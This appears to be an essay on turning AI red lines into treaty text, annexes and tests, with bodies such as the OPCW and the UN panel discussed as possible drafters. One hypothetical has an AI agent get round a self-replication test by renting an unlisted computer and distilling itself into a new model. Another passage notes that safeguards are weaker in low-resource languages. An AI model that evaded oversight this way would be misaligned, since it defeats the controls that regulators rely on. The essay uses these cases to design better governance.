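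Looser wording can also make a deal possible. Diplomats sometimes choose a phrase because each side can read it differently, a practice known as constructive ambiguity. In November 1967 the UN Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Arab governments read this as all the territories, as the French version suggests, while Israel read it as some of them. The vote was unanimous, and a text that named the territories would probably have failed. Governments still disagree about what the phrase means almost 60 years later.

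Ambiguous treaty language works best when nobody has to apply it soon. The leading AI developers release new models every few months, so a dispute over a vague capability limit would probably arise within a year of the signing.

Statements that sound similar can also imply different bans. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the lead organisers of the Global Call, reports that almost all countries at the UN favoured some red lines. He quotes China as saying that AI must remain under human control, and France as saying that no life-or-death decision should pass to a weapon operating "without any human control". China's statement covers all AI, while France's covers only weapons and would be satisfied by even very slight human control.

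### The case for exact words

A vague red line leaves each party to judge its own conduct. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the phrase "responsible AI", which governments use for military systems, is so open to interpretation that it undermines the consensus it is supposed to build. In practice, powerful states would have the most influence over what such terms mean, so a small country may be safer with a numerical limit.

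Vague red lines also make it easier for governments to avoid responding when one is crossed. Suppose a treaty obliges its parties to stop selling AI chips to any country that permits "dangerously autonomous" systems. A government whose companies earn billions from those sales has a strong incentive to call the evidence unclear. If the treaty names a test and a pass mark, that government can still refuse to act, but it would be openly violating the treaty.

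Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law in Freiburg, says in an interview with Sonntagsblatt (*KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky*) that lawyers can turn an agreed red line into fairly watertight rules, but that the political will is missing. Her model is the Antarctic Treaty, whose parties agreed on a common aim and allow unannounced inspections of their research stations.

Vöneky is probably right about uses of AI, where lawyers have long experience, but capabilities are different. She describes high-risk models as ones that exceed human intelligence, set their own goals, form alliances and improve themselves. A lawyer can write that no party may permit such a model, but needs an engineer to determine when a model has set its own goal. Vöneky also wants clearer liability for cross-border damage. Liability rules can be worded more loosely because courts apply them after the harm, but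 that is too late when the harm is irreversible.

### A general ban with a technical annex

The usual compromise is to put a general prohibition in the main text and the definitions, numbers and tests in a technical annex. Parliaments ratify the treaty once. Experts then propose changes to the annex, and the parties adopt them without going back to their parliaments, as they did when they added Novichok agents to the chemical weapons lists.

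The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gives a majority more power. Two-thirds of its parties can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already controls, and the change also binds those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which each country decides whether to ratify. An AI treaty could similarly let a majority make an existing test stricter, but not create a new red line.

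*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a discussion paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, instead proposes that governments quickly adopt a convention with shared objectives and principles, accompanied by specific protocols on the most urgent issues. A protocol is normally a separate agreement that each country can choose whether to join. That makes it easier to start, but the countries that matter most may stay out of the protocols. For example, the United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol.

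The most detailed plan for the UN comes from New York University. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a single framework with six annexes, which governments would complete in 24 months.

| Months | Work | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | Consultations and a survey of existing initiatives | Agreement on the six annexes |
| 6 to 18 | Roundtables, based mainly on submissions from the UN scientific panel | Technical briefs on safety thresholds and test methods |
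| 18 to 24 | Drafting and negotiation | A text for the General Assembly |

Their annexes are six separate agreements or papers on subjects such as access to computing power and the use of AI in elections, not technical lists attached to a ban. Only the first, a framework for evaluating the most advanced models, would contain the kind of material a red line needs. It would set common tests, risk categories and thresholds for disclosure, so governments would know how to measure a model before they had agreed what to do about the result. That order could be an advantage. Seismologists likewise prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban before governments had agreed on the ban itself.

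The larger package would let countries trade concessions. A government with no data centres might accept strict tests in return for access to computing power. But it could also hold up the tests until it gets that access. Camelli and de Mooij themselves describe the Global Dialogue as a non-negotiating forum, with no new money from the UN's regular budget. Unless governments change that mandate, they would have to negotiate the final text somewhere else.

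### One line, step by step

The draft line on self-replication shows what an annex would have to cover. Suppose the main text says, "No party shall permit an AI system to copy itself to a computer outside its operator's control." The annex would then define a working copy and set out the test. A system would do a series of long jobs in a closed network and fail if it made even one unauthorised copy. The procedure and figures below are illustrative.

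| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any party, or the treaty's technical committee, submits a test | None |
| Trial | Laboratories in five countries, including the United States and China, run it separately on the same models | 60 days |
| Advice | The committee reports how often the laboratories disagreed and what each possible pass mark would catch | 30 days |
| Vote | The parties choose the pass mark by a two-thirds majority | 30 days |
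| Start | The test becomes binding on all parties | 60 days |
| Review | The committee checks the test every six months | Continuous |

The parties would have a new test about six months after someone proposed it. By comparison, the new chemical lists took effect 27 months after the Novichok attack in Salisbury.

At the advice stage, the committee would give the parties a choice like this one, which assumes that each job costs $500 and the jobs are independent.

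| Jobs in the test | Chance of catching a system that copies itself once in 1,000 jobs | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18 per cent | $100,000 |
| 1,000 | 63 per cent | $500,000 |
| 3,000 | 95 per cent | $1.5 million |

The largest developers would hardly notice $1.5 million, but a university laboratory might have to give up its project. The committee can calculate the table, but it has no scientific way to decide whether missing five dangerous systems in 100 is acceptable, so the parties have to vote.

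The voting rule could decide whether the main powers join. With a two-thirds majority, countries without large AI companies could impose a test on the United States and China, which would probably leave or never sign. Drafters could also require a majority of the countries that host leading developers. If there are only two such countries, both must agree, so each has a veto. Scher and colleagues accept something close to this, since their proposed agreement centres on a coalition led by the United States and China.

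Suppose that, eight months after the vote, an agent finds a way round the test. It rents an unlisted computer and trains a smaller model there to imitate its own answers, which engineers call distillation. The smaller model can do nine-tenths of the original's tasks, but its weights are new. The agent passes because the test checks for copied weights.

The main text's general wording helps here, because the agent has arguably copied itself. The committee could issue a temporary rule within a week, for example that any unauthorised model counts as a copy if it completes 80 per cent of the original's standard tasks. The treaty could prevent one country from blocking the rule by letting it stand for six months unless three-quarters of the parties vote against it.

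The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way when one party demands an inspection of another. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. No party used this procedure in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because demanding an inspection amounts to an accusation, which is a serious diplomatic step. Governments might be readier to use a temporary rule that applies to every developer, because they wouldn't have to accuse anyone.

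The agent's home country might still object that the smaller model is a different system. Laboratories from neutral countries can rerun the tasks to check the figure of nine-tenths, but a legal panel should decide whether a distilled model counts as the system "itself", because that is a question of interpretation. The agent would stay offline in the meantime, which could be very expensive for its developer, so the panel would need a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

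The treaty would also need a fallback in case the panel stops working. The World Trade Organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. Under an AI treaty, the temporary rule could remain in force until a panel meets. The old test could likewise remain in force until the parties agree on a new one. If it expired before then, and no model could be released without a test, a government that wanted to stop AI development could do so by blocking agreement. Keeping an outdated test in force is safer than a total halt or no test.

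### Which body could write the annex?

No existing organisation has both the technical skill and the authority for this job.

| Body | Members | Speed | Could it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts, including Americans and Chinese | A report each year, with shorter briefs | It could compare thresholds, but choosing one would strain its mandate |
| Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | Two days a year | No, it does not negotiate |
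| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States but not China | Months for a joint test | It could develop one, but not impose it |
| OECD | Mostly rich democracies; neither China nor Russia | Faster than the UN | It could recommend one |
| ISO, the largest standards body | National standards bodies, including the American and Chinese ones | About three years for a standard | It could publish one for voluntary use |
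| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | 193 states | 14 months for its AI report | Its experts could propose one for chemical misuse |
| UNESCO subgroup on red lines | Campaigners and academics | No deadline | It could only suggest one |

Camelli and de Mooij wrote in January 2026, before the scientific panel had published anything, that it defines evaluation protocols and "recommends benchmarks". The United Nations describes the panel's first report more modestly, as an "evidence-based assessment", and the members call their work non-prescriptive. They could still do useful work within those limits, such as reporting that one test detects self-replication twice as often as another, without telling governments which pass mark to adopt.

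The Global Dialogue is less suitable. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, welcome its openness but point out that it has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They also regret that the United States stayed outside it or on its margins. Most of the leading developers are based there, so the forum can hardly settle a test for their models without US participation.

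According to The Future Society, participants in the Athens session saw the OECD as essential for a shared vocabulary, the safety institutes as useful for thresholds on self-improvement, and the standards bodies as a way to translate red lines into technical requirements. The institutes are probably best placed to run trials, because they already test advanced models. But they would need Chinese partners, or Beijing could dismiss the results as Western.

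China may prefer its World AI Cooperation Organization to write the details. According to Völkerrechtsblog, this is the first dedicated AI institution that a major power has formally proposed. In July 2026 the Russian lawyer Kira Sazonova told the state news outlet Vesti that the organisation had been founded, with China and Russia taking part, and that it would develop standards of control. If it and the Western institutes each write a test for self-replication, a developer could pass one and fail the other.

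The OPCW offers the best evidence of how a treaty's own experts handle AI. Its Director-General set up a working group on the recommendation of its Scientific Advisory Board, and the group's mandate began on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group has 15 experts, according to AiXist (2025), a consortium of campaign groups. It held its second meeting in Shanghai, at a centre for AI cooperation among the BRICS countries (OPCW, *Summary of the Second Meeting*, 2025). Experts from Australia, Austria, South Africa and South Korea led its four subgroups.

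The group published its findings in March 2026 as OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Slides from OPCW (2026) show that the experts had to examine the "risks and indicators of misuse" as well as how AI could help the organisation's own work. Indicators are useful to drafters because inspectors can look for them. On Germany's behalf, Korczynski (2026) welcomed the report's 16 key recommendations and a new post for an AI adviser in *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*.

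This is encouraging because a small international group with a clear mandate finished in 14 months and held a meeting in China. But the experts only gave advice, on a subject where a prohibition already exists, and several generations of AI models came out while they worked. The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposes that experts and diplomats in other fields draft red lines too.

Biological weapons are an obvious next field, but their treaty has no scientific body of this kind. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, tried out such a body in Trieste in February 2024. Over two days, 38 experts from 32 countries took AI as their test subject and asked for continuous review of AI trends. American support is conceivable. Segerie notes that Trump told the General Assembly the United States would lead in developing an AI system to check compliance with the biological weapons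 ban.

### Definitions without a new treaty

The Athens participants preferred gradual harmonisation to waiting for a treaty, and suggested building red lines into existing tools such as government purchasing, loan conditions and industry-specific rules. For example, a health ministry could refuse to buy any AI system that has not passed a self-replication test. If ten other ministries copied the clause, its definition of self-replication would have been tested in contracts and disputes before any diplomat proposed it for a treaty.

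Participants also suggested model laws, which countries can adopt and adapt. They named UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law body, as a possible author. More than 80 countries have based their arbitration laws on a model it published in 1985. For weapons of mass destruction, several participants wanted courts to apply the existing treaties to AI, because new talks might produce weaker ones.

Another of their ideas was a market for inspection, in which governments would set the acceptable level of risk and licensed private firms would test models against it. These firms could probably hire engineers more easily than a ministry can. But they would compete for the developers' business, which would give them a reason to be lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies that depended on fees from banks gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed.

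Gradual harmonisation suits products that companies sell, but it does much less to control models that developers use only internally or that armies build for themselves. It would also proceed only as fast as national politics allows. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest a faster version in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They propose that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on testing and independent audits, and agree on red lines before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

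Lawyers could act even sooner. *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that warnings from AI companies' own leaders demand urgent international legal efforts. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has worked around deadlocked governments before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he and other experts formed the Oxford Process, which issued statements on how existing law applies to cyberattacks on hospitals, elections and other targets. More than 100 specialists signed each statement. In Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*, Koh says that official groups "were all stalemated", and the lawyers now plan to address AI.

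Such a statement could help establish, for example, that a state is responsible when its AI agent shuts down a foreign hospital. It would help much less with self-replication, because there is little existing law to interpret, and a statement signed by 100 lawyers would not legally require any developer to run a test.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

One objection to having experts write the annex is that they would be making political choices. Suppose a treaty banned any system with a "non-trivial" chance of killing everyone and left a scientific panel to decide what counts as non-trivial. No experiment can show whether one chance in 10,000 is trivial. The panel would be deciding how much risk to accept on behalf of billions of people who never elected it, and some of its members might have worked for the companies concerned. *AI governance through global red lines can help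 prevent unacceptable risks* assigns the task of drawing boundaries to policymakers, regulators and experts together, which leaves open who decides when they disagree.

The standard reply is that scientists should estimate the consequences and governments should choose. International food safety already works this way. A scientific committee calculated how much residue of ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, was safe in meat. In 2012 governments adopted limits based on its work by 69 votes to 67. The EU and China, which had opposed the limits, kept their bans on the drug. Governments still made the decision, but they continued to disagree despite the committee's calculation.

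The division of labour is also imperfect, because experts decide which consequences to report. The 200-job test catches only 18 per cent of systems that copy themselves once in 1,000 jobs, but almost all of those that do so once in ten. A committee that reported only the second figure would make the cheapest test look excellent. The parties could reduce this problem by telling the committee in advance which failure rates to report and requiring it to publish its members' disagreements and ties to developers.

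Human rights groups want a wider change in who is consulted. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at the Geneva session on red lines in July 2026 called on policymakers to use existing records of harm "rather than waiting for scientific consensus to act". Aneja and Gupta also want evidence from affected communities to be considered as legitimate as scientific and governmental work, and to have formal ways to shape the Dialogue's findings.

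This makes most sense for red lines on how AI is used. People who have lost benefits because of a faulty algorithm can describe the harm better than the algorithm's designers can. The Geneva participants also observed that uses can become unacceptable because of their scale. A test that examines one camera system at a time would not detect that 50 permitted systems together follow everyone in a city, so the treaty would need general wording to cover that case.

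Communities can also improve technical tests. At another session that day, researchers explained that it is much easier to get round a model's safeguards in languages with little training data. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon in English and 70 per cent in Amharic. Its average is 84.5 per cent, but an attacker will write in Amharic, using a translation program if necessary. The annex should therefore use the refusal rate in the worst language rather than the average, and the committee would need Amharic speakers to write the test requests.

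Giving every kind of evidence equal weight would be harder to defend when the question is whether a model can copy itself, because a repeated experiment should outweigh testimony there. A workable arrangement would let any group submit a case it believes the test has missed, and require the committee to test that case and publish the result.
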